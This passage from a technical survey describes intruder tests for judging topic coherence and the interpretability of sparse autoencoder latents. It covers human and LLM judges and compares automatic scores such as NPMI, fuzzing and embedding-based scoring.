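An intrusion test can fail to detect that a topic mixes two themes. Suppose a topic's top words are "violin, cello, piano, tax, budget" and the intruder is "glacier". Most people would probably pick "glacier", and the topic would get a perfect score even though it mixes music with public finance.

Morstatter and Liu (2016), in *A Novel Measure for Coherence in Statistical Topic Models*, changed one thing about the test. They told judges that two of the six words did not belong, and asked for both. One choice should be the planted intruder, so the other has to be one of the topic's own words. If all five fit equally well, judges have no reason to prefer one and their choices scatter. If one word stands out, most judges pick it. The researchers measured the scatter by the entropy of the choices:

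$$\mathrm{MPCT}_k=-\sum_{i=1}^{5}p_i\log_5 p_i$$

Here *p*_i is the share of these choices that went to the topic's word *i*. (The paper does not state the base of the logarithm, but base 5 fits the published scores, which run from 0 to 1.) Higher is better. Some examples:

- If the choices spread evenly over all five words, the score is 1.
- If half the judges pick "tax" and half pick "budget" in the topic above, the score is 0.43.
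- If nine of ten judges pick the same word and the tenth picks another, the score is 0.20.

Morstatter and Liu tested 185 topics produced by fitting latent Dirichlet allocation to 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Judges always found the intruder "shipping" in the topic "canada, canadian, north, ontario, http", but the topic scored only 0.202 on the new measure, presumably because of "http". Judges also always found the intruder "bubblegrunge" in the topic "film, series, show, television, films", and that topic scored 1.

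Across all topics, the correlation between the new measure and model precision was only 0.09, and the researchers concluded that the two capture different aspects of a topic. That is probably true, but their choice of intruders may have exaggerated the difference. The researchers chose words with low probability in the topic but, unlike Chang and colleagues, did not require them to have high probability in another topic. Judges can reject words like "bubblegrunge" and "anagarika" just for being strange. If this made most intruders easy to find, model precision would hardly vary, so it could not correlate strongly with any other measure.

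The new measure also has a flaw. Choices scatter when all the words fit, but they can also scatter when none do. Every judge in 2009 found "unionist" among "choice, count, give, i.e., simply", and a second choice from that list would be close to random, which would give this incoherent topic a high score. The correlations with automatic scores are a reason to worry about this. Topics with a higher NPMI scored lower on the new measure (−0.58), and the UMass formula gave a similar result (−0.44). The best predictor was a WordNet-based distance between the top words (−0.84), but that result is hard to reconcile with the other two because it suggests that topics with similar words scored higher.

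### Forty papers without a human judge

In 2021, Hoyle and colleagues examined how researchers evaluated neural topic models. They collected forty papers that each introduced such a model, discussed interpretability and compared the model with an earlier one. All forty claimed better coherence, and none had asked people to evaluate the topics.

The automatic evaluations were also often hard to reproduce. Only ten papers clearly named the reference corpus for their coherence score, and only five tuned the settings of all the models they compared. A new model with tuned settings may beat an older one with default settings even if it is no better.

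The papers relied on the 2014 evidence for NPMI, which came from three older kinds of topic model. Nobody had checked whether that evidence held for neural topic models, whose topics often looked quite different. Hoyle and colleagues called this the validation gap.

To close it, they compared latent Dirichlet allocation, fitted by Gibbs sampling, with two neural models, Dirichlet-VAE and the Embedded Topic Model. They fitted all three to about 28,500 Wikipedia articles and 273,000 New York Times articles. For each model and corpus, they kept the setting with the highest NPMI, which gave 50 topics each and 300 in total.

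Workers from the recruitment site Prolific rated how related each topic's ten top words were, on a scale from 1 to 3. Others did a word intrusion test using five of those words and an intruder. The researchers had simulated how many answers they would need to detect a difference of four coherent topics out of 50 with 90 percent probability. They collected about 15 ratings and 26 intrusion answers per topic, compared with answers from eight judges in 2009.

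Dirichlet-VAE clearly scored highest on NPMI, and latent Dirichlet allocation was a clear second. On Wikipedia, the average NPMI of the top five words was 0.256 for Dirichlet-VAE and 0.156 for latent Dirichlet allocation. The human results were much closer together, with average ratings between 2.5 and 2.8 and intrusion accuracies between 70 and 80 percent. Dirichlet-VAE did better in the intrusion test, while latent Dirichlet allocation did better in the ratings.

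The correlations for single topics were all positive but moderate:

| Human measure | Topics from | NPMI | C_V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word intrusion | New York Times | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Word intrusion | Wikipedia | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Ratings | New York Times | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Ratings | Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.40 |

These are rank correlations with Wikipedia as the reference corpus. A single worker's ratings had an average correlation of 0.75 with the other workers' ratings, which is much higher than the correlations between the scores and the workers' ratings.

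Hoyle and colleagues also estimated how often a coherence score would lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion. They repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics from a corpus's 150 topics, treated them as the output of two models, and tested for a significant difference in the automatic scores and in the human ones. When one set scored significantly higher on NPMI, the human scores failed to confirm the difference in 31 to 48 percent of cases, depending on the corpus and the human task. For C_V, the range was 19 to 45 percent.

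This is a hard test, because two random draws from the same pool rarely differ much in quality. Errors would probably be less frequent for two models that differ greatly in quality. But a new topic model is usually only a little better than the last one, if at all, so most comparisons between models are hard too.

### Why people and NPMI disagreed

Part of the disagreement comes from words the workers didn't know. Workers reported knowing most of a topic's words over 90 percent of the time for latent Dirichlet allocation and the Embedded Topic Model, but only 70 percent for Dirichlet-VAE. Workers who knew the words in the "spore, basidia" topic gave it an average rating of 2.6, while those who didn't gave it 2.1.

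When the researchers left out the answers of people who didn't know the words, Dirichlet-VAE's human scores improved considerably. The correlation between NPMI and the ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.59 for the New York Times and from 0.41 to 0.51 for Wikipedia. Unfamiliar words therefore explain some of the gap between automatic and human scores. Even then, the best automatic score indicated a false winner in about one case in six.

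Hoyle and colleagues also suggest that neural models may have an unfair advantage on NPMI. Many of them use word vectors, and Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that training such vectors can amount to compressing a table of PMI values. A model that starts from these vectors already has information close to what NPMI measures, so it could produce high-scoring topics that describe the documents poorly. This is plausible, but it can't explain the result of their own experiment, in which the Embedded Topic Model, the only one of the three models that uses word vectors, had the lowest NPMI.

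Dirichlet-VAE's lead probably has more to do with its narrow topics. In latent Dirichlet allocation, the word probabilities of a topic add up to one, so a word needs to be frequent to reach the top of the list. Dirichlet-VAE drops this constraint, which may let a rare but very typical word outrank a common one. NPMI tends to be high for rare words that occur together, and choosing the setting with the highest NPMI out of 164 strengthens this effect. Some neural models had also reached NPMI values far above those in the 2014 data, so nobody knew whether a higher score still meant better topics.

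Sometimes the human tasks themselves were flawed. One New York Times topic had the words "bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market, listed, kitchen, broker, weeks". It comes from real estate listings and would be useful to anyone browsing the newspaper, but only 23 percent of workers found the intruder. They did no better on a topic from death notices that included "condolences" and "mourns", although they gave it an average rating of 2.6 out of 3. The list of abbreviations from earnings reports got a low rating, but 77 percent of workers found its intruder. A coherence score can't match both human measures when they differ this much.

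### Specialist texts

Most of the evidence for coherence scores came from news and encyclopedia articles, while people who use topic models often study narrower collections of text. Doogan and Buntine (2021), in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, tested the scores on tweets about Australian politics. They compared latent Dirichlet allocation with MetaLDA, a model for short texts that uses word vectors.

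Their judges worked more like social scientists. Four experts tried to write a label for each topic's ten top words, instead of rating the topic or looking for an intruder, and produced 3,120 answers. Two experts also read the 30 most typical tweets from each of 120 topics and agreed on a label for each set.

None of the coherence scores correlated significantly with the number of experts who could label a topic, or with how well their labels agreed. The topic "red, wear, flag, blue, gold, black, tape, tie, green, iron" had the ninth-highest NPMI of 60 topics, but the experts couldn't label it. They labeled another topic "Gun control" because of words such as "law, bill, power, gun", but its tweets were about a law against foreign interference. A test that uses only a topic's top words can't catch this kind of mislabeling.

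The choice of which topics to average also affected which model scored higher. MetaLDA had the higher average NPMI among the best 20 or 50 percent of topics, but latent Dirichlet allocation had the higher average over all topics, so a researcher could report either model as the better one.

A count of zero to four experts is a coarse scale, and Wikipedia is a poor reference corpus for hashtags and slang, so a finer scale and a more suitable corpus might have produced some correlation. When Doogan and Buntine computed NPMI from Australian news articles instead, it correlated at 0.83 with how well the word labels matched the tweet labels. But that figure is only for the top quarter of the topics from latent Dirichlet allocation, about 15 topics, and it was one of many correlations they tested.

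Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, used judges who knew the subject. They fitted six kinds of topic model in three sizes to 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals, and five philosophy students did a word intrusion test with 330 items. Top2Vec had the highest C_V, between 0.72 and 0.80, but the lowest intrusion accuracy, at 69 percent. BERTopic had the second-lowest C_V, between 0.52 and 0.62, and the highest accuracy, at 90 percent.

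The students had some training in the field, so unfamiliar words are a less likely explanation than in the 2021 experiment. The researchers also checked whether some models had received easier intruders. Accuracy was slightly lower when the intruder was similar to the topic's words (a correlation of −0.145), but correcting for this did not change the ranking. But the researchers computed C_V from the journal articles alone, and Röder and colleagues had found that it can perform much better when computed from Wikipedia.

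The problem extends to topic models that follow themes over time. *When Lexical Change Misleads* (2026) compares a coherence score for such models with the judgments of three people. For one model of scientific papers, the correlation over 20 topics was 0.007.

### Checking for repeated topics

A model could get an excellent average coherence by returning one good topic fifty times with small changes, and neural topic models sometimes do something like this. Hoyle and colleagues therefore discarded all settings in which two topics shared any of their top five words, then chose the remaining setting with the highest NPMI.

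Many researchers instead report topic diversity, the share of distinct words among the top words of all topics:

$$\mathrm{TD}=\frac{|U|}{K\cdot N}$$

*K* is the number of topics, *N* is the number of top words per topic, and *U* is the set of all distinct words among them. Fifty topics with ten words each give 500 words in total, counting repeats. If 400 different words appear, the diversity is 0.8. Fifty identical topics would have a diversity of 0.02.

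The formula only compares spellings, but two topics about movies can have no word in common, and clearly different topics may share "bank" for good reason. The value also tends to fall as the number of topics grows. In the philosophy experiment, the value for latent Dirichlet allocation fell from 0.80 with 10 topics to 0.66 with 50, so it's best to compare models with the same number of topics.

Prouteau and colleagues designed a task called topic word mixing to find out whether diversity corresponds to anything people notice. A judge sees eight words and decides whether they come from one topic or two. Half the items show the top eight words of a single topic, and the other half combine the top four words of one topic with the top four of the topic most similar to it. If the model has split one theme into two topics, the mixed list will look like a single topic.

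Five other students answered 467 of these items. Top2Vec, which had almost perfect diversity, also had the best F1 score (an average of precision and recall), at 0.80. But four of the other models had similar scores even though their diversity differed considerably. The students agreed much less than in the intrusion test, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.27 compared with 0.69. The task was deliberately hard, and the results also depend on coherence, because an incoherent topic may look like two topics.

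Word mixing also addresses the problem that Morstatter and Liu raised. If a single topic has four words about music and four about taxes, judges will probably answer "two", and the topic will count as a failure.

### What automatic scores are still good for

Human evaluation is expensive. Hoyle and colleagues spent $2,085, including a pilot test, on judging 300 topics, or about $7 per topic. At that rate, judging all 49,200 topics from the settings they tried would have cost about $340,000. NPMI needs only word counts, which a researcher can reuse for every model. It also gives the same result each time if the paper specifies the reference corpus, the window and the number of words.

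The scores do contain some information. All of the correlations that Hoyle and colleagues found between NPMI or C_V and human judgments were statistically significant. Doogan and Buntine, who found almost no correlation, still expect coherence scores to play a critical role, especially with a reference corpus that suits the texts.

It therefore seems reasonable to use NPMI to discard clearly bad settings and then ask people to compare the remaining ones, roughly as Hoyle and colleagues did. But picking the highest-scoring setting favors narrow topics, so people should see several good candidates. Most of the forty papers claimed that one model beat another because its average NPMI was slightly higher, and the evidence does not support that inference.

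### Language models take the tests

A large language model (LLM) can read the same instructions as a crowd worker and answer in seconds. In *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT both tasks for the 300 topics that Hoyle and colleagues had evaluated with people. To imitate differences between workers, they shuffled the words and used a setting that makes the answers vary. The table shows rank correlations with the human results. The last column shows the agreement between groups of people, which is a rough upper limit for the correlations.

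| Human measure | Topics from | NPMI | C_V | ChatGPT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word intrusion | New York Times | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Word intrusion | Wikipedia | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Ratings | New York Times | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Ratings | Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

ChatGPT's ratings were clearly better than the coherence scores and close to the upper limit, even though the researchers had chosen the most favorable settings for NPMI and C_V. In the intrusion test, ChatGPT did no better than the coherence scores.

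The LLM's accuracy on intruders was almost the same as that of people, 72.2 percent compared with 71.2 percent, but it failed on different topics, so its failures didn't show which topics people would find confusing. Matching people's average accuracy is therefore not enough for a judge.

The results depended heavily on the choice of LLM. The open model FLAN-T5 XL reached a correlation of only 0.25 with the ratings of all topics, and two other small models mostly failed.

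*Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics* (2023) uses a version of the intrusion test with no planted word. An LLM names the topic and lists every word that doesn't fit, and the score is the average share of words it leaves off the list. If it lists two of ten words, the topic scores 0.8. This could catch stray words like "http", but without a planted word there is no right answer to check the LLM against.

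Developers of new topic models soon adopted LLM judges. *S2WTM* (2025), for example, introduces a topic model and reports that GPT-4 rated its topics highest, with an average of 2.7 out of 3. It cites the 2023 study by Stammbach and colleagues for the method. That study checked ChatGPT on topics from three models, but later researchers apply other LLMs to topics from new models, which risks a second validation gap.

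### From word lists to documents

When Stammbach and colleagues used an LLM to choose the number of topics, they encountered the "Gun control" problem, in which a topic has a clear word list but the wrong documents. They fitted 20 models with between 20 and 400 topics to each of two collections, and measured how well each model's grouping of the documents matched existing human categories.

The LLM's ratings of the word lists did not reliably predict this match, with correlations of 0.61, −0.38 and 0.03 in three comparisons. They then had the LLM label each of a topic's ten most typical documents and checked whether the labels were the same. This measure correlated with the match at 0.59, 0.72 and 0.72. In *LLM Reading Tea Leaves*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues also argue for judging topics and documents together, and propose an LLM-based score that does so.

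Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025), in *ProxAnn*, built an evaluation around the way researchers use topics to categorize documents:

1. A judge reads 15 top words and seven typical documents of a topic and writes a label for the category.
2. The judge sees seven further documents, for which the model gives the topic a range of high to low proportions, and rates from 1 to 5 how well each fits the label.
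3. The judge ranks the same seven documents by how well they represent the category.

A topic does well if documents with higher proportions of it get better ratings and ranks. The researchers tested eight topics from each of three models on Wikipedia articles and on summaries of US congressional bills. At least three people judged each topic, and six LLMs did the same tasks. Latent Dirichlet allocation did at least as well as the two newer models.

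They then used the results to rank the topics from best to worst, and compared the rankings by Kendall's τ, the share of topic pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that 70 percent of pairs are in the same order. The table compares several rankings with the human one.

| Ranking | Ratings, Wikipedia | Ratings, bills | Ranks, Wikipedia | Ranks, bills |
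|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI | −0.15 | 0.01 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| One person, compared with the others | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

NPMI was no help in this test. Each value is uncertain by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 because there were only 24 topics per corpus. NPMI was not designed to measure whether documents fit a topic, but topic-model researchers have used it to choose models for that purpose.

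The larger LLMs did about as well as one person, and the researchers concluded that the best ones are a reasonable substitute for a single annotator. This is a low standard, because one person's ranking of the topics for the bills hardly agreed with the other people's rankings (last row). Disagreement between annotators is also a useful sign that a topic is vague, and the researchers list the lack of this signal as a main limitation of their LLM judge.

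LLMs seem to do better when they compare whole models. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), which introduces topic models built from sparse autoencoder latents, has an LLM read a document and decide which of two models describes it with better topics. The paper combines many of these comparisons into one score per model, as in a chess rating. These scores agreed strongly with scores from human comparisons on two collections. Averaging over many documents removes much of the noise, as averaging did for NPMI in 2014.

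Ratings of single topics remain less convincing. *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) reports that an LLM gave its top rating on a three-point scale to both a topic about parsing and one about Russia, but the ratings did not capture differences in how people interpreted the topics. That comparison covers only 15 topics.

LLM judges and coherence scores can also contradict each other. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) compares them over 90 topic models on each of three corpora. NPMI's correlation with an LLM's ratings was 0.55 on one corpus but −0.34 on legal texts. UMass, the weakest score in the 2015 comparison, correlated with the LLM's ratings at 0.57 to 0.65 on all three. The 90 models differ in their number of topics, so UMass and the LLM may agree partly because both give lower scores to models with more topics. The comparison has no human judgments, so it can't show whether NPMI or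 the LLM was wrong about the legal topics.

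## The intruder test applied to sparse autoencoder latents, 2025 to 2026

Researchers also used language models to judge sparse autoencoder latents. At first, one model wrote an explanation of a latent, and another tried to predict from it where the latent would be active. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) left out the explanation. They showed people and language models a latent's activating examples together with an intruder, much as Chang and colleagues had done with the words of a topic.

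### Scoring a latent through a written explanation

The usual way to score a latent automatically has three steps:

1. Run the language model over a large collection of text and record where the latent is active.
2. Show some of the activating examples to a second language model, the explainer, which writes a short explanation such as "units of measurement".
3. Give the explanation to a scorer, also a language model, and test how well it predicts where the latent is active in other text.

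The result is an auto-interpretability score. In the oldest version, simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent is active on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. Bills and colleagues introduced simulation for neurons in 2023. It needs a capable scorer and a lot of computing, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed several tasks that need less computing. Two of them, detection and fuzzing, are now common.

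In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and several short texts, and says which texts activate the latent, without having to identify the token responsible. In fuzzing, each text has some tokens highlighted, and the scorer says whether the latent is active on those tokens. If the explanation is about positions in American football, the scorer in detection should pick a sentence about a tight end and reject one about the names of months. In fuzzing, it should also reject a sentence about football coaches if the highlighted word is "about".

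Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest version of simulation. They also had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted the texts that activated the latents. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

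All of these scores depend on the explanation as well as the latent. In July 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, gave the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the explainer writes only that it is active on "stop", the scorer will predict activation in far too many places. If the explainer mentions only "don't", the scorer will miss the cases with "won't". Either explanation would lower the latent's score, even though the latent itself is clear.

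For the same latents, an explainer's explanations got lower detection and fuzzing scores when it saw only the examples with the strongest activations than when it saw examples of all strengths. But Paulo and colleagues found that explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those by Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were similar to a person's. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than the choice among good explainers.

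A low auto-interpretability score can mean that the examples have nothing in common, that the explainer missed what they share, or that the scorer misapplied a good explanation. The score can also be low because the pattern is hard to put into one sentence, and Paulo and Belrose object to this case in particular. They call a latent interpretable if a person can tell activating from non-activating examples, even if no one can describe the difference.

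### The test step by step

Their test applies this definition directly. It follows the word intrusion test of 2009 and a suggestion by Klindt and colleagues, who had recommended intrusion tasks for measuring the interpretability of neural networks. A judge gets five short texts, which the researchers prepare as follows:

1. Collect texts that activate the latent, sort them by how strongly they do so, and divide them into ten equal groups (deciles).
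2. Choose one decile at random and take four texts from it.
3. Take an intruder from texts that activate other latents but not this one.
4. Cut every text to 32 tokens.
5. In the four activating texts, highlight the tokens on which the latent is active. In the intruder, highlight random tokens, as many as the activating texts have on average (rounded down).
6. Shuffle the five texts, number them, and ask which one is the intruder.

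For a latent that represents units of measurement, the four activating texts might mention 2,000 kg of steel, 10 tons of wheat, 2 g of sand and 10 days, each with the unit highlighted. The intruder might be about someone walking a dog. With five texts to choose from, a random guess is right 20 percent of the time. The latent's score is the judge's accuracy over many such items, averaged over the deciles.

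The researchers show whole texts because many latents are active on more than one token in a text, sometimes on several in a row. Single words would also hide the context. A topic gives the word "stop" one fixed probability, and a word vector gives it one fixed value per dimension, but a latent can be active on "stop" in one sentence and inactive in the next. If judges saw only the active words of the latent for "don't stop" and "won't stop", they would see "stop" repeated, which looks like a latent for the word itself.

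Judges need several examples to identify the theme that the intruder doesn't fit. Klindt and colleagues illustrate this with "apple, orange, android", where the intruder is "android" if the theme is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems. Four activating texts usually narrow down the theme.

| | Topic models | Word vectors | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the protocol | Chang and colleagues | Subramanian and colleagues | Paulo and Belrose |
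| Component tested | Topic | Dimension | Latent |
| Genuine items | Five most probable words | Four words with the highest values | Four texts of 32 tokens from one decile of activation |
| Intruder | Word with low probability in this topic and high probability in another | Word from the bottom half of this dimension and the top 10 percent of another | Text that activates other latents but not this one |
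| Chance level | 1 in 6 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| Judges | Eight paid workers per topic | Three paid workers per dimension | The researchers themselves, and language models |
| Score | Share of judges who find the intruder | Share of dimensions where the majority finds it | Share of items answered correctly, averaged over deciles |

Like the rule for word vectors, the rule that the intruder must activate other latents excludes almost nothing. The autoencoders in the main experiment keep the 32 largest latents for every token, so almost any text activates some latent, and the intruder is close to random text. This makes the test easier than the 2009 version, in which the intruder had to be an important word of another topic.

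Sampling from all deciles makes the test harder. In the tests on topics and word vectors, judges saw only the top words, so a topic whose twentieth word was nonsense could still get a perfect score. A latent can't get a high average score unless its weaker activations make sense too.

The judge also sees new examples in every item, so a stray example affects only the items that contain it, whereas "taxis" in 2009 affected every judgment of its topic. Suppose that 10 percent of a latent's activating texts are unrelated to the others, and that a judge who sees several texts that don't fit picks one of them at random. About a third of the items will then contain a stray text besides the intruder, and the expected accuracy is 82 percent. If 30 percent of the texts are strays, it is 55 percent. The score therefore falls gradually as the latent's quality declines, as it should.

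### How people and language models did

Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with about 32,000 latents each on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They served as the human judges themselves and answered 10 to 20 items for most of the 105 latents they tested.

Average accuracy was 64 percent, and 78 percent on the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent. Most latents therefore have a pattern that a person can recognize from four examples, though often not a clean one.

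The 78 percent on the strongest activations is more comparable than the other figures to the 68 and 75 percent that SPINE's dimensions reached in the same five-item format, because SPINE's judges saw only top words. The comparison is still inexact, because taking the majority vote of three crowd workers raised SPINE's scores, and the judges behind the 78 percent were experts on autoencoders.

The authors also knew how they had built the items. They tried to limit one advantage of human judges, which is that a person remembers earlier items from the same latent while a language model starts afresh each time. They therefore mixed the latents, so that few items from the same one came in a row, and did not show which decile the examples came from. But after ten or more items for a latent, a person will probably remember something about it. This may be part of the reason why most latents got higher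 scores from the authors than from Claude Sonnet 3.5. Paulo and Belrose read the difference as good news, because it suggests that Claude doesn't find the intruder through obscure patterns that people can't see. (A judge can also find the intruder through surface cues that people do see.)

Claude answered 50 items per latent, and the rank correlation between its scores and the human scores was 0.83. This is about as high as one could expect, because the human scores, with 15 answers per latent, have a lot of sampling noise. If the latents' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.25, even a judge that finds exactly the same latents clear as people do would reach a correlation of only about 0.9.

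It is also far higher than the correlation of only about 0.36 found in 2023 between ChatGPT's and people's success at finding intruders in topics. Claude Sonnet 3.5 is a stronger model, but the materials also differ. The topics all came from models tuned for high coherence, while the latents ranged from meaningless to perfectly clear, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach.

The intruder test removes the explainer from the measurement, but the score still depends on the ability of the language model used as judge. In the paper, the Pearson correlation with human scores is 0.83 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 0.80 for Gemini Flash 2.0, 0.78 for QwQ 32B, 0.76 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B. The smallest model found only 27 percent of the intruders, so most latents would look meaningless to anyone who relied on it.

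The agreement between people is less certain. A second person also answered the items for 40 latents, and the two people's scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. Each score is based on three to five items per latent, so it can take only a few values, and the gap between 0.86 and 0.69 may be partly chance.

### Comparison with fuzzing and detection

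Another table in the paper compares the scoring methods and gives a correlation of 0.75 between people and a language model on the intruder test. The table doesn't name the judge, but it is probably Llama 3.1 70B, which the researchers used for their larger experiments and has almost the same correlation (0.76) in the table of judges. Further tables repeat the comparison for Gemma 2 9B and Pythia-160M, without human judges. For Pythia, the researchers tested skip transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. The last two rows below show a method that compares the examples by computer, without a language model as a judge.

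| Method | Human intruder accuracy, SmolLM2 | LLM intruder accuracy, SmolLM2 | LLM intruder accuracy, Gemma 2 9B | LLM intruder accuracy, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder test with an LLM judge | 0.75 | | | |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Detection | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Example embedding scoring | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Example embedding scoring without fine-tuning | 0.42 | 0.46 | | |

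Fuzzing scores predict the human intruder scores as well as a language model's own intruder scores do. This is surprising if explanations are the problem that Paulo and Belrose describe. If the explainer often wrote bad explanations for clear latents, many of those latents would get low fuzzing scores, and the correlation would be weaker. The result suggests that a good explainer usually finds the pattern if there is one. Explanations could still distort the scores, because errors that lower all scores equally don't change the correlation.

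Detection does much worse, probably because its scorer sees only plain text, while people in the intruder test and the scorer in fuzzing see the activating tokens highlighted. If a latent is active on commas in lists, a person can notice the highlighted commas at once, but the detection scorer has to decide which texts would activate the latent from the explanation alone.

The correlation of 0.48 may understate how well detection works, because the comparison uses human success at the intruder test as the standard, which favors methods that resemble the test. When people rated explanations instead, detection (0.59) was not far behind fuzzing (0.69). Still, the low figure matters because detection is widely used. SAEBench, a popular benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders, uses a form of detection with GPT-4o mini as the judge. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, such scores rarely show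 statistically significant differences between types of autoencoder. Either the types are about equally interpretable, or detection is too insensitive to tell them apart.

The main advantage of the intruder test over fuzzing is therefore that it is simpler and easier to interpret. It needs no explainer, so researchers don't have to write a prompt for one or decide which examples to give it. Two research groups that use the same judge and the same items should get similar scores, and a low score has fewer possible causes.

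### Intruders from another activation level

Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower for the weakest activations than for the strongest, but it stayed clearly above chance. For the most interpretable latents, it remained above 75 percent even in the weakest deciles. A latent's weak activations may therefore not mean the same thing as its strong ones.

To find out, Paulo and Belrose changed the intruder. All five texts now activate the same latent, but four come from one decile and the fifth from another. Llama 3.1 70B took this test for 3,700 latents. The expected result depends on what kind of latent it is:

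- A latent may represent a single yes-or-no property, such as whether a text is in Arabic. If so, the strength of the activation carries no further meaning, texts from all deciles look alike, and accuracy should be about 20 percent.
- A latent may represent a single property that comes in degrees, such as anger. If so, neighboring deciles should be hard to tell apart and distant ones easier. It should also make no difference which level is in the majority, since one mildly annoyed text among four furious ones stands out about as much as one furious text among four mildly annoyed ones.

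The results match neither expectation. Llama found the intruder 51 percent of the time when four texts came from the strongest decile and one from the weakest. When most of the texts had weak activations, its accuracy was essentially never above chance, and it fell to around 13 percent when the intruder was a strong text among weak ones.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents can't be both monosemantic and yes-or-no. The 51 percent is an average, so in principle a minority of latents could produce it, if Llama found the intruder every time for 39 percent of the latents and guessed for the rest. But nobody gets every item right. If Llama's accuracy on the distinguishable latents was 78 percent, the same as people's accuracy on ordinary intruders among the strongest activations, then about 53 percent of the latents must be distinguishable, so the conclusion seems right, but only narrowly.

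The experiment also gives little support to the idea that latents represent properties that come in degrees. That may be true of some latents, but as a general account it doesn't explain why the results depend so much on which level is in the majority.

A more likely explanation is that strong activations resemble each other and weak ones are a mixture. For example, the strong activations of Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent were almost all on Arabic script, while its weak ones were mostly on other text. A weak example therefore stands out among four strong ones, but four weak examples have no clear pattern for a strong one to break. Accuracy below 20 percent means that Llama chose the strong example less often than random guessing would. Perhaps the strong example was the clearest case of a pattern that was only faint in the weak ones, so that one of the weak ones looked like the odd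 one out. No people took this version of the test, so some of the asymmetry could be specific to Llama.

### Example embedding scoring

Running an intruder test on every latent of a large dictionary requires many calls to a capable language model. Paulo and Belrose therefore also tried a method that needs less computation. It uses an embedding model, a small network that turns texts into vectors so that similar texts get similar vectors. They adapted this method from tests in which people choose between two images.

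If a latent is interpretable, the texts that activate it should be closer to each other than to other texts. The program takes a set of activating texts with vectors **e**⁺ and a set of non-activating texts with vectors **e**⁻. It then takes one further text of each kind, called the queries, with vectors **q**⁺ and **q**⁻, and computes

$$\Delta_+=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_i\cos(\mathbf{q}^+,\mathbf{e}_i^+)-\sum_i\cos(\mathbf{q}^+,\mathbf{e}_i^-)\Big)$$

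$$\Delta_-=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_i\cos(\mathbf{q}^-,\mathbf{e}_i^-)-\sum_i\cos(\mathbf{q}^-,\mathbf{e}_i^+)\Big)$$

*N* is the number of texts in each set. Each Δ measures how much closer a query is to texts of its own kind than to texts of the other kind. If the activating query has an average cosine of 0.7 with the activating texts and 0.5 with the others, Δ₊ is 0.2.

The program repeats this with many sets and queries and summarizes the results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen activating query looks more like the activating texts than a randomly chosen non-activating query does. The AUROC is 0.5 if the embeddings contain no information about the latent and 1 if they separate the two kinds of query perfectly. All activating texts in a set come from the same decile, as in the intruder test.

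The method did poorly at first. In their July preprint, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used a ready-made embedding model with only 22 million parameters, and they suspected that its embeddings did not reflect the highlighting. An ordinary embedding model gives almost the same vector to "the dog chased the ball" whether "dog" or "chased" is highlighted, though the two versions could be examples of completely different latents. In the 2026 version, the scores without fine-tuning still correlate at only 0.42 with the human intruder scores.

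The researchers then fine-tuned a model with 400 million parameters to place texts that activate the same latent close together. For training, they made 100 sets of texts for each of about 300 latents from a transcoder that they did not use for the evaluation. The correlation with the human scores rose from 0.42 to 0.78, compared with 0.75 for the unnamed LLM judge and 0.83 for Claude. These differences from the two judges don't mean much with only about 100 latents.

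The fine-tuned method depends partly on explanations, because the researchers trained its embedding model only on latents that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, which are explanation-based scores. This may be one reason its scores agree better with fuzzing (0.87) than with anything else. The good result on Gemma 2 9B suggests that the method carries over to larger models, though that test used only 50 latents and no human judges.

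The embedding model also had trouble distinguishing activation levels, though this hardly matters for screening a large dictionary. It separated strongly activating texts from non-activating ones well, but when it compared texts from two activation deciles of the same latent, the AUROC reached only 0.7, even for the most distant pairs.

### Intruder tests on search engines and proteins

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, ran a similar test a month before the preprint. They trained autoencoders on the vectors that a search system uses to match questions with passages. These vectors represent whole passages, so nothing needs highlighting. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the nine passages that activated a latent most strongly and one random passage that did not activate it, so the chance level is 10 percent.

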